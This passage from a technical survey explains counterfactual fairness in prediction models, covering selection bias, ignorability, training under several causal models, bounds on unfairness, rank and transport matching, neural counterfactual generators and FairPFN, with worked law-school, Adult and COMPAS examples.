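The applicant who scored 55 has U = 5 and would have scored 65 in group 0. She looks ordinary to the analyst because everyone from group 1 in the data has the same score and the weaker half of the group is missing. The analyst will say that in group 0 she would have been equally likely to score 55 or 65, an average of 60.

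### Selected samples

Fawkes and colleagues argue that this problem affects most datasets used in research on fairness. The usual causal models assume that the background variables are independent of one another and that the protected attribute has no cause in common with any other variable. Together these assumptions imply ignorability. (Silva, as the second section explained, denies that the criterion itself requires models of this kind.)

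For the law school data, with sex as the protected attribute, ignorability strangely implies that every man who applied would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT had he been born female. It also implies that these men's grades would then have had the same distribution as those of the women who actually applied. Fawkes and colleagues ask readers to imagine the same claim about the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have been there had they been born female.

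In their formal argument, they accept ignorability for sex in the general population, because sex at birth is close to random. They don't accept it for race even in that population, because a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the model does not solve this, because their race is correlated with the education, wealth and neighbourhood of the families they were born into.

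By Proposition 2, a model of the usual kind can have the correct counterfactuals for the people selected into a dataset if and only if ignorability holds among them. Ignorability is necessary because it follows from what these models assume. It is sufficient because, when it holds, one can build a correct model by letting each person's background variables be the features that person would have in each group.

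The proposition guarantees that a correct model exists, but an analyst may not find it. Both models in the coin example are of the usual kind and satisfy ignorability, but at most one of them is right.

Under Proposition 3, selection would have to make two ratios equal for every record. The first is the chance of selection for people in one group who have that record, divided by their whole group's selection rate. The second is the chance of selection that the same people would have had in the other group, divided by that group's selection rate. Fawkes and colleagues describe this condition as a scaled version of counterfactual fairness, applied to selection.

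The college's applicants fail this test. People in group 1 who score 55 are certain to apply, and half of group 1 applies, so the first result is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. In group 0, where everyone applies, the same people would have scored 65, so the second result is 1 ÷ 1 = 1.

Researchers could justify the usual models if their data came from a census or a random sample of the population. Otherwise they would have to argue that the influences on selection happen to balance exactly. Law school applicants are neither a census nor a random sample, and Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect an exact balance.

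For some datasets, the selection rule alone shows that no model of the usual kind can have the correct counterfactuals. The Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, comes from 1994 US census data. It includes everyone in that data who meets certain conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. Women were only 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. If a model of the usual kind had the correct counterfactuals, then by Proposition 3 a woman's chance of selection would be 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man, so it could never exceed 47.5%, even if she met every condition. For the law school data, the equivalent ceiling is 75.3%, and the conclusion depends on the argument about who applies.

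These results show that a model is wrong, but not how wrong. If selection into the dataset is mild, the model's counterfactuals might be close to the truth. An analyst can also learn more about selection by collecting data on people who did not apply, whereas no amount of data would reveal ρ. But such data may not exist, and without them the analyst has to guess how the background variables depend on A.

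Fawkes and colleagues consider whether the usual models might be used to answer a different causal question. One such question is what an applicant would have been like if they had been of the other sex and still applied. But nobody can tell which people would have applied either way. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when patients in a three-year trial die of other causes, because they cannot tell who would have survived under both treatments. Another question is what would happen if an applicant's sex were different only from the moment of application. But GPA and LSAT scores come before that moment and should stay the same, so the calculation would amount to swapping the applicant's recorded sex.

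### An applicant with a disability

Fawkes and colleagues add an example in which the protected attribute is a severe disability that halves the time a person can study each day. Someone who has nevertheless finished college, taken the LSAT and done well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding grades without the disability. A model that assumes ignorability implies that she would have been an average applicant without it. A predictor that is fair under this model therefore does not account for what she overcame.

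Silva replied that counterfactual fairness does give her credit. Suppose the predictor is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of the scores a person would get with and without the disability. Compare a woman who has the disability and a man who doesn't, both with the same actual score. If nobody would score higher with the disability than without it, she would score at least as high as he would both with it and without it, so her prediction is at least as high as his.

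We can check both claims with the college's applicants if group 1 is the people with the disability. The table shows the average of each applicant's two scores, first under the true equation and then under a model that assumes ignorability.

| Applicant | True equation | Assuming ignorability |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disability, scored 55 | 60 | 57.5 |
| No disability, scored 55 | 50 | 55 |
| No disability, scored 65 | 60 | 60 |

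Silva's conclusion holds in both columns, since the applicant with the disability always ranks above the applicant without it who had the same score. But under the true equation she is level with the strongest applicants, while under the other model she is halfway between the strong and the weak. Silva is right that the definition can recognise her achievement, but, as Fawkes and colleagues argue, a model of the usual kind, fitted only to people who applied, will underestimate it. Silva's comparison also assumes monotonicity, which is plausible for a disability of this kind but which, again, data cannot confirm.

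### What the full data-generating process must include

Checking whether a program that calculates its prediction from A and X meets the definition requires knowing, for every record and every other group, the distribution of the features that people with that record would have had in that group. No dataset contains this information. Anyone who had it could run the program on those features and compare the predictions. This check does not require the equation for the outcome Y, although a designer needs data on Y to make the predictions accurate.

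Writers on fairness often say that the criterion requires knowledge of the full data-generating process. To supply the missing distribution, that process has to include:

1. A definition of the change in A. It must state what would have been different about the person's life and from what moment. This is partly a social and moral judgement.
2. The causal graph, including any unrecorded causes that variables share. Experiments and statistical tests can rule out some graphs, but experiments on race or sex itself are rarely possible.
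3. An equation for every feature that A affects. It must give the feature's value for each combination of its causes, so that it determines how the same person would fare in each group. Data can show whether the equation produces the right distribution within each group, but not whether it matches each person with the right counterfactual.
4. The joint distribution of the background variables, including any dependence on one another and on A. Ignorability is an assumption about this part, and without randomisation the records cannot confirm it.
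5. The process that selected people into the data, and how it depended on their group, their features and their background variables. To learn about it, an analyst needs information about the people who were left out.

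## Working with several causal models, or with bounds

A college that cannot establish the true causal model can still limit the harm from a wrong one. It can train a predictor to be roughly fair under several models at once, test how much a hidden cause would affect the predictor's fairness, or calculate the range of unfairness consistent with its records. Each method replaces the single assumed model with a set of models, and its guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set.

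### Training under several models at once

Suppose two experts disagree about the entrance test. One thinks that membership of group 1 lowers a score by ten points, and the other thinks it has no effect. The college predicts first-year marks with the formula

Ŷ = b(X + cA) + a constant,

where b is the number of marks per test point and c is a bonus for applicants from group 1. If the first expert is right, an applicant from group 1 would have scored ten points more in group 0 but would have had no bonus, so her prediction would have changed by b(10 − c). If the second is right, it would have changed by −bc. Both changes are zero only if b is zero, and then everyone gets the same prediction. But a bonus of five points limits both changes to 5b. With b = 0.5, her prediction changes by 2.5 marks whichever expert is right.

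The researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness turned this kind of compromise into a training method the same year. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, call a predictor f *(ε, δ)-approximately counterfactually fair* if, for every record and every other group a′,

P(|f(X(a), a) − f(X(a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest change in the prediction that the designer tolerates, and δ is the tolerated probability of a larger change. If the causal model gives each person only one counterfactual record, the condition is that the prediction changes by at most ε. When ε and δ are both zero, the general condition is the stricter version of the criterion that the original paper considered and rejected.

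To train the predictor, the designer fits each candidate model, uses it to compute everyone's counterfactual features, and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{a′ ≠ aᵢ} μⱼ(f, xᵢ, aᵢ, a′).

The first term is the average prediction error over the n people in the training data. The second adds up the unfairness under each model j, and λ sets its weight. The penalty for one person under one model is

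μⱼ = max{0, |f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − f(xᵢʲ(a′), a′)| − ε},

where xᵢʲ(a′) is the record that model j says the person would have had in group a′. Changes smaller than ε cost nothing. If a model allows several counterfactual records for the same person, the designer draws a sample of them and averages the penalties.

In the example, with b = 0.5 and ε = 1, each expert's model adds a penalty of 1.5 for every applicant. Reducing b to 0.2 removes the penalty, but the prediction then uses the test score less. The designer tries several values of λ and keeps the smallest that meets the fairness condition.

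The finished predictor needs only a person's recorded features and group, whereas FairLearning has to infer U for every new applicant. Russell and colleagues also considered building a fair predictor for each model and averaging the predictors, weighted by each model's probability. They rejected this because the average could be badly unfair under every model, and a regulator might want a limit on the worst case.

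They tested the method on Black and White students in the law school survey, using the knowledge model and the additive model from the original paper as the two candidates. The predictor became less accurate as they reduced ε. They also predicted reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, using the data ProPublica published in the COMPAS dispute and two causal models that differed in some of their arrows. With small δ, the classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of an unrestricted classifier as ε grew. Some of the settings were lenient. A linear classifier matched a neural network once ε reached 0.13 with δ at 0.5, which allows a defendant's prediction to change by more than 0.13 with a probability of one half. They also required the condition to hold for only 95% of individuals.

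A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method still needs a finite list of known causal models, so it does not solve the basic problem of not having the right one. For example, if group 1 actually loses twenty points on the entrance test, the college's compromise formula is off by 7.5 marks, not 2.5. The candidate models can also share a mistake. Both law school models assume that the background variables are independent of race, so fairness under both gives no protection if that assumption is false.

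### Hidden causes of two features

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, replace the list with a continuous range of models. Their starting model of the law school data has arrows from race to GPA and LSAT and from GPA to LSAT, with independent error terms. The alternative models have the same arrows, but the error terms have a correlation p, as they might if a hidden factor such as family support raised both scores. The test has five steps:

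1. Fit the starting model and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Choose a value of p and fit the alternative model.
3. Use the alternative model to compute the scores each student would have had if they had been of another race.
4. Work out the residuals of those scores under the starting model, and feed them to the predictor.
5. Average the squared difference between each student's two predictions.

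The result is how counterfactually unfair the predictor would be if the alternative model were true. A designer can repeat the test with larger and larger correlations. Alternatively, the designer can decide how much unfairness is unacceptable and ask experts whether the correlation that would produce it is plausible. Statisticians have used this kind of reasoning since at least Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

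With more than two features, the designer cannot simply set every correlation to its limit, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if two error terms are uncorrelated with each other, a third cannot have a correlation above about 0.71 with both. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use an optimisation program to search for the most harmful set of correlations within the limit.

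On the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones did. The pattern was similar for a model that predicted the health of National Health Service staff from their satisfaction at work. In both cases unfairness stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one with race among its inputs and one without. But those figures measure how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much the predictions would change with a person's race, so the comparison is not very informative.

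A numerical example shows why the correlation had so little effect. Suppose that being in group 1 lowers GPA by 0.2 and also directly lowers the LSAT score by 4 points, and that each GPA point adds 20 LSAT points. The total loss on the LSAT is 4 + 20 × 0.2 = 8. If a hidden factor raises both scores, a regression will overestimate the effect of GPA. It might estimate 25 LSAT points per GPA point and a direct loss of 3. Both estimates are wrong, but the total is still 3 + 25 × 0.2 = 8. The predictor therefore subtracts the right amount, and a student's residuals are the same in both worlds.

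The same reasoning applies to curved equations if the fitted equations are flexible enough. The unfairness in the experiments must then come from imperfect fitting, for example the penalty that the researchers put on large coefficients. They suspected that a slight misfit caused the initial rise and numerical instability caused the final one.

A hidden factor correlated with race would be more dangerous, because the regression would get the total wrong. The experiments do not cover this case, since their error terms are correlated with one another but not with race. The method also assumes that the graph is right and that each student's error terms would have the same values in both worlds.

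### What the records alone allow

The college could also make no assumption about how individual applicants would respond to a change of group. Suppose that group membership is random, and that X = 1 for 60% of people in group 0 and 50% of people in group 1. Let s be the share of people who would have X = 1 in either group. Then 0.6 − s would have X = 1 only in group 0, and 0.5 − s only in group 1, so the share whose X depends on their group is

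(0.6 − s) + (0.5 − s) = 1.1 − 2s.

The records show that s is at most 0.5. It is at least 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, because shares of 60% and 50% must overlap by at least that much. So between 10% and 90% of people would have a different X in the other group. The range also depends on a person's record.

| Actual record | Lowest chance that X would differ | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, X = 1 | 17% | 83% |
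| Group 0, X = 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Group 1, X = 1 | 0% | 80% |
| Group 1, X = 0 | 20% | 100% |

These figures prove, without any structural equation, that the prediction Ŷ = X is unfair to at least a tenth of the population. That lower limit equals the gap between the two groups. If group membership were not random, every range in the table would run from 0% to 100%.

### Calculating bounds for a predictor

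Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, derive bounds for a predictor with many inputs. They assume that the causal graph is known and that the background variables are independent of one another, but don't assume any particular equations. They consider people with a given profile, meaning specified values of some or all features, and ask how often those people would get a positive prediction if they belonged to another group. The answer is unidentifiable exactly when the profile includes a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the prediction.

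Their bounds use the best and worst values such a feature could have had. Let X = 1 now mean a high test score, and suppose the college admits 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers, whatever their group. A low scorer from group 1 has a 30% chance of admission. In group 0, her chance would have been either 30% or 80%, so the difference is between 0 and 50 percentage points.

These bounds don't account for how common high scores are. According to the table above, at least 20% of the low scorers in group 1 would have scored high in group 0, so their average chance would have been at least 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. The difference is therefore between 10 and 50 points, so the college now knows its rule is unfair to these low scorers.

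*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave a general procedure that uses all the information of this kind. It first lists every way each variable could respond to its direct causes. For a yes-or-no feature with one yes-or-no cause, there are four: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. The unknowns are the shares of the population with each combination of responses, which must add up to one and reproduce the recorded data. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under such constraints, then gives upper and lower bounds on the unfairness. These bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions, because the program covers every causal model that fits the graph and the data.

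The number of possible responses grows very fast with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable has 16 possible responses if it has two yes-or-no causes, and 65,536 if it has four. Wu and colleagues point out that one needs to list them only for the variables that make the answer unidentifiable.

The next table compares the two sets of bounds on simulated data, where the researchers knew the true answer. Each row is one profile, and the numbers are changes in the probability of a positive prediction.

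| True change | Wu, Zhang and Wu | *PC-Fairness* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 |
| −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
| 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 |
| 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 |

If an auditor tolerates changes of up to 0.1 in either direction, the older bounds are too wide to determine whether any of the four cases is fair. The newer bounds show that the second case is fair and the third is unfair. On the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the newer bounds were between 0.04 and 0.27 wide and determined whether the treatment was fair for five of eight profiles, compared with four for the older method.

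All these results assume independent background variables. When Wu and colleagues added a hidden common cause to their simulation and bounded the effect along some of the causal paths, every interval was exactly 1 wide. One ran from −0.455 to 0.545, and the true value was 0.151. An interval that wide means the counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the data did not narrow its range.

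### Training a predictor to satisfy the bounds

A designer can use bounds both to audit a predictor and to repair it. Wu, Zhang and Wu take the output of any classifier and change some of its decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the decision and the person's features. They use a linear program to find the probabilities that minimize errors while keeping both bounds within 0.05 of zero for every profile.

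They compared this with two of Kusner and colleagues' approaches on the Adult data, starting from a logistic regression. On new cases, the unrestricted classifier was 77.2% accurate, and one that used only non-descendants of sex was 66.9% accurate. The repaired classifier reached 69.5%, so using the bounds recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A classifier based on the residuals of an additive model reached 73.9%, but its bounds showed that it was unfair for some profiles.

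The additive assumption can fail badly, as it did in the simulated data, where all the variables were binary and their true equations were not additive. For one profile, changing the protected attribute raised the residual-based classifier's probability of a positive decision from 0 to 1.

### Ranges that depend on a prior

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allow for hidden common causes and an unknown graph, and still obtain intervals much narrower than 1. They do this by treating some causal models as more probable than others:

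1. A causal-discovery program finds the graphs that are compatible with the statistical dependences in the data.
2. The analyst removes graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal charge affects a person's age.
3. For each remaining graph, a sampling program draws thousands of complete causal models, favouring those that are more probable given the data and a prior distribution. It computes the unfairness in each one.
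4. The analyst pools the results and reports the range that contains the middle 95%.

A hidden variable could have infinitely many values, but Rho and colleagues prove that the program needs only a limited number to represent any possible data and any value of the unfairness measure. For a cluster of four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough.

The 95% range omits models that fit the records perfectly but have a low prior probability. In the example with shares of 60% and 50%, a uniform prior on s from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a range of 12% to 88%, while a prior concentrated near s = 0.5 could give a range of 10% to 20%. More records would not help to choose between the two priors. Rho and colleagues note that the smallest and largest sampled values can approximate the worst-case bounds instead.

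They applied the method to COMPAS scores, counting anything above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows how the probability of a high score would change if a female defendant had been male.

| Prior offences | Current charge | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Two or fewer | Felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| More than two | Misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| More than two | Felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |

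The ranges are about 0.4 wide, and two of the four include zero. For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences, being over 30 would have raised the probability of a high score by between 0.01 and 0.37, depending on the charge. The sampling program did not converge for younger defendants with fewer offences, so there is no result for that group.

Rho and colleagues found an effect of exactly zero for race because the graph they used has no causal path from race to the COMPAS score. In that graph, the whole gap of 25 percentage points between African-American and other defendants comes from hidden common causes. The conclusion that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race therefore follows from the graph alone. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap is still evidence of unfairness, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against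 African-Americans.

### Choosing features when the graph is partly unknown

Causal-discovery programs can often detect that two variables are connected but not which one causes the other. They then output a graph with arrows for some connections and plain lines for others. This graph represents every graph one can make by giving the lines directions without changing the implied independences. A feature may be a descendant of A in all, some, or none of these graphs.

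Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, gave a test that sorts features this way. By Lemma 1, a predictor that uses only features that are certainly not descendants of A is counterfactually fair, whichever of the graphs is true. The designer doesn't need equations or background variables, but the partly directed graph has to be right.

For race or sex, the test is simple. If no recorded variable causes A and there are no hidden common causes, the features certain to be non-descendants of A are those statistically independent of it. This usually leaves few features. The test also relies on faithfulness, which fails in model 2 of the coin example. The test would classify X as a non-descendant there, although a predictor based on X would be unfair to everyone.

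Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, try to keep more of the information. They consider each set of features that might be the descendants of A, calculate bounds like those of Wu, Zhang and Wu for each set, and adjust the predictions so that even the worst case stays within a chosen limit. They compared the approaches on the Adult data:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Unfairness |
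|---|---|---|
| All features | 78.7% | 0.193 |
| Certain non-descendants only | 70.4% | 0.097 |
| Certain non-descendants and possible descendants | 71.2% | 0.116 |
| Su and colleagues | 75.3% | 0.043 |

In theory, the second row should show no unfairness. Su and colleagues warn that a single reversed arrow in a learned graph can make a descendant look like a non-descendant. Nobody knows the true graph for the Adult data, so they picked one at random from those compatible with the graph they had learned. The last column therefore measures unfairness on the assumption that the learned graph is correct, and real unfairness could be larger.

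### Auditing a predictor under many graphs

An auditor can also repeat the whole audit for many graphs and see how much the result varies. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) draws random samples from the training data, runs a causal-discovery program on each, and lists all the graphs that come out. The auditor can forbid certain arrows beforehand. For each graph, the method fits linear equations, computes everyone's counterfactual record and feeds it to the classifier. It then reports two switch rates:

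- The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one in the other group.
- The negative switch rate is the share of people with a positive prediction who would have had a negative one.

On the Adult data, the researchers tested three income classifiers that did not use sex. When the discovery program could draw arrows in any direction, the audit found no clear discrimination. The main uncertainty was in the negative switch rate for men, the share of men predicted to be high earners who would have lost that prediction as women. The researchers then specified that sex, age, race and native country come before education, work and marriage. With this ordering, the switch rate rose, its interval narrowed, and the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

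Meanwhile, uncertainty about the arrows for sex and its descendants rose from 0.65 to 0.76 on the paper's scale, where 0 means all the graphs have the same arrows and 1 means every arrow is as likely to be present as absent. The GPA and LSAT example shows how the audit could become more certain at the same time. If nothing in the data causes sex and all the equations are linear, the total effect of sex on each feature is the same however the arrows run between the other features. Graphs that differ only in those arrows can therefore still give each person the same counterfactual record.

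The intervals are therefore narrow largely because the method always assumes linear equations and no hidden causes. There is also an error somewhere in the Adult results, because the paper reports 29 different partly directed graphs from ten samples, and each sample produces only one.

In a simulated example, the result depended heavily on which arrows were forbidden. A logistic regression had a positive switch rate of 58% (interval 50% to 67%) when the protected attribute could affect both features. The rate fell to 0.4% (interval 0% to 7%) when the researchers forbade the arrow from the attribute to one of the features.

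Real data from Broward County show the same dependence. The researchers trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race, and specified that race, age and sex come before a defendant's criminal record. Between 27% and 42% of the White defendants with a favourable prediction would have lost it if they had been Black. For one classifier, the rate and both ends of its interval were 28.8%. Rho and colleagues had found that race had an effect of exactly zero in data from the same county. They were auditing the COMPAS score rather than these classifiers, but the main difference is that their graph has no arrow from race to a defendant's criminal record. Deciding whether that arrow belongs requires evidence about how police and courts treat Black and White people, which defendants' records do not contain.

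## Learning or matching the missing counterfactuals

Bounds show how much the records leave undetermined, but they are often wide, and a college has to give each applicant a single forecast. Many methods therefore estimate one counterfactual record for each person and train a predictor to treat the actual and estimated records alike. A common way is to add a fairness penalty to the prediction error, as Russell and colleagues did. The penalty can be, for example, the average squared difference between a person's two predictions. If the estimated records are right and the penalty falls to zero, the predictor is counterfactually fair. The actual records cannot determine anyone's counterfactual, so each method needs a further assumption to select one, and this assumption is sometimes hard to find.

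### Keeping each person's rank

The simplest assumption is that a person would have the same rank in either group. Suppose that women's scores on a test are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, and men's with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. A woman at the 30th percentile of women's scores has 45.8 points. The 30th percentile of men's scores is 53.7, so on this assumption she would have scored 53.7 as a man. A woman at the 90th percentile would have scored 75.4 instead of 60.3. Unlike the equation X = 60 − 10A + U, rank matching allows some people to lose more points than others.

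Matching by percentile assumes that if one woman scores higher than another, she would also have scored higher had they both been men. For normal distributions, this sets ρ, the correlation between a person's scores as a woman and as a man, to 1. If ρ were −1, the records would look the same, but a woman at the 30th percentile would have scored 66.3 as a man, which is the 70th percentile for men.

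Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, extend rank matching to records with several features. The designer supplies the data and a causal graph. In their example, sex affects education and salary, education affects salary, and a bank wants to predict whether a person will repay a loan. The procedure adjusts each woman's record in causal order:

1. Find the rank of her education among women, and replace it with the education at the same rank among men.
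2. Find the rank of her salary among women with her actual education, and replace it with the salary at the same rank among men with her adjusted education.
3. Train any classifier on the men's original records and the women's adjusted ones.

Suppose she has 14 years of education, more than 60% of women, and the man at that rank has 15. If she earns more than 30% of the women with 14 years of education, her adjusted salary is the one that exceeds 30% of the salaries of men with 15 years. Her actual record and her counterfactual record as a man lead to the same adjusted record, so the classifier gives both the same prediction and the designer doesn't need a penalty. (Generali Lince and colleagues match ranks too, but they match the ranks of predictions among people of equal ability.)

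Features with only a few values require randomness. If 40% of women and 60% of men have a degree, a woman without one could have any rank in the bottom 60% of women. Men at a third of those ranks have degrees, so the procedure gives her a degree with probability one third. Two women with identical records can therefore receive different adjusted records.

Plečko and Meinshausen assume that nothing in the model causes A, that the background variables are independent, and that each feature increases with its own background variable. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the last assumption, which concerns ranks. If it is false, the counterfactuals may be wrong and the predictions may be unfair to individuals. The predictions will still satisfy demographic parity if the procedure adjusts every feature that A affects, because the women's adjusted records then have the same distribution as the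 men's records, however the procedure pairs them.

### Matching whole records

One can also match the groups without a causal graph. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) treats a counterfactual model as a way of pairing the records of one group with those of another, such as women with men. The women's counterfactual records must have the same distribution as the men's actual records, and the pairing must be the same in both directions.

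There can be infinitely many such pairings. Pairing every woman with a man chosen at random corresponds to ρ = 0, but De Lara and colleagues reject this because a woman's own record would then have no bearing on her counterfactual. They propose optimal transport, which chooses the pairing with the smallest total cost, where the cost of a pair is usually the squared distance between its two records. Suppose two women scored 40 and 50, and two men scored 50 and 60. Pairing 40 with 50 and 50 with 60 gives a total of 10² + 10² = 200. Pairing 40 with 60 and 50 with 50 gives 20² + 0² = 400. Optimal transport therefore chooses the first pairing, which keeps the ranks, as it does in general for a single feature and squared distance.

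De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the same counterfactuals as certain causal models, including linear models with additive background variables. A designer can use these counterfactuals in a fairness penalty instead of those from a causal model. The method compares the women with men who actually exist, so it also needs ignorability.

With several features, the choice of distance does much of the work that a causal model would otherwise do. Consider four law school applicants.

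| | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 3.0 | 150 |
| Second woman | 3.5 | 148 |
| First man | 3.1 | 146 |
| Second man | 3.6 | 152 |

In these units, the optimal pairing matches the first woman with the second man, because their LSAT scores are only two points apart. If the school records GPA out of 40 instead of 4, the optimal pairing matches her with the first man, whose GPA is close to hers. This change of units alone lowers her counterfactual LSAT score from 152 to 146. Researchers usually rescale features to a common spread first, but this is also a choice that doesn't follow from how sex affects grades.

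De Lara and colleagues built on *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019), which introduced an auditing method. An auditor matches the members of one group to members of the other and lists everyone whose prediction differs from their match's. This list, called the flipset, is divided into people who do better than their match and people who do worse. With exact matching between equally large groups, the two parts are the same size if and only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity. If the parts are equal in size but large, the classifier may still be treating particular kinds of people unfairly.

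They tested this on arrest data that Chicago used to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting. They deliberately built a biased classifier that relied only on age and the number of drug arrests, which is correlated with race. Of 3,683 Black people whom the classifier marked as high risk, 1,290 had a white match marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people marked as low risk had a white match marked as high risk. The features that differed most between the 1,290 and their matches included drug arrests, so the audit found the bias they had built in. For comparison, when they matched two groups with identical distributions, the prediction changed in each direction for about 3% of people because of matching errors.

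Another result from Chicago shows a drawback of working without a causal graph. Among people classed as high risk by the original scores, the white people were all quite young, while the Black people's ages varied more. The matching apparently paired some older Black people with younger white people, and 102 Black people marked as low risk had a high-risk match. Race does not cause age, so a causal model would have left each person's age unchanged. Black and colleagues recommend using a flipset to decide what to investigate, and do not claim that it proves causation.

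### Neural networks that generate counterfactuals

Designers can also train a neural network to generate the counterfactual record. One early approach used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a record into a probability distribution over hidden numbers, which stand in for the background variables U. The decoder turns hidden numbers back into a record.

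*Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) uses two sets of hidden numbers. The designer first divides the features into those that A affects and those that it doesn't. If A is sex, for example, it affects whether someone could have attended a women's college, but not their year of birth. The first set of hidden numbers accounts for the features that A affects, and the second set accounts for the rest. Training rewards the networks for reconstructing the records, keeps the hidden numbers close to a standard normal distribution, and penalises any dependence between the first set and either A or the second set. The second set may be correlated with A, because a feature can be correlated with A without being caused by it.

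To generate a counterfactual, the designer encodes the person's record, changes A, and decodes the result, keeping the features that A does not affect unchanged. These are Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Kim and colleagues prove that the counterfactual is correct if the model recovers the joint distribution of the hidden numbers and the recorded variables. But the records do not contain the hidden numbers. A decoder that reversed the sign of a hidden number for men would fit the records equally well, because a standard normal distribution is symmetric, but it would move the woman at the 30th percentile to the men's 70th. The design of the networks and the randomness of training determine which counterfactual the model produces.

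Generative adversarial networks, the other early approach, train two networks against each other. Xu and colleagues used them in 2019 to generate fair synthetic datasets, and Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues adapted the idea to prediction in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023). Their generator takes a person's whole record and produces two versions of the features that A affects, one for each group. A second network, the discriminator, receives the person's actual features and the generated counterfactual ones and estimates which are real. The generator learns to make the two hard to tell apart, while a further term in its objective keeps its version of the actual features close to the recorded ones. The designer then trains the predictor with a penalty like the one at the start of this section.

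Ma and colleagues prove that when A affects a single feature, and that feature always rises or always falls with its background variable, such a generator can narrow the counterfactual to two answers, one in which the person keeps their rank and one in which it is reversed. The woman at the 30th percentile would score 53.7 as a man if she keeps her rank and 66.3 if it is reversed. The two answers are close only if people in the same group with the same unaffected features have similar scores. With two affected features there can be infinitely many answers, because rotating a pair of independent standard normal variables through any angle doesn't change their distribution.

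To guard against choosing the wrong answer, Ma and colleagues train ten generators and penalise the predictor for the largest unfairness measured with any of them. But all ten might produce the same answer. If they produced both answers, a perfectly fair predictor would have to give the same forecast to a woman at the 30th percentile, a man at the 30th and a man at the 70th, so it could no longer distinguish weak candidates from strong ones equally far from the median.

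More recent methods use networks that follow a causal graph. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) still generates counterfactuals first and then trains a predictor on them, and it requires the designer to supply the graph. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) uses a causal normalizing flow, a single invertible network that converts a record into values of the background variables and back, so each record has exactly one counterfactual. Such flows usually make each feature increase with its own background variable, so they preserve ranks as Plečko and Meinshausen's procedure does.

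### Pretraining on invented causal worlds

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) adapt TabPFN into a predictor that works without a causal graph from the user. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, pretrained on millions of synthetic prediction tasks drawn from structural causal models (*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, 2026). It reads a table of examples and predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

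FairPFN's pretraining repeats the following steps:

1. Generate a random structural causal model with a protected attribute that has two values and no causes.
2. Use it to produce a table of records in which the attribute influences the features and the outcome.
3. Remove the attribute's influence and compute a fair outcome for each person, with the same background variables.
4. Show the transformer part of the original table, including the biased outcomes, and have it predict outcomes for the remaining people.
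5. Adjust the transformer to bring these predictions closer to the fair outcomes.

Robertson and colleagues did this with about 1.5 million causal models, which took about three days on one graphics card. To use the result, a bank supplies its table and says which column is the protected attribute. The prediction approximates

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ,

where y is the fair outcome, x the person's record, D the bank's table and φ a causal model. It is an average over causal models, weighted by how well each one fits the table and how often the generator produces models of that kind.

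The second weight, p(φ), supplies the missing causal knowledge. If two models fit every possible table equally well, as in the coin-toss example, more data cannot change their relative weights. The researchers' generator then determines those weights, much as the prior did in Rho and colleagues' ranges. A user who supplies no graph is assuming that the real world resembles the generator's models.

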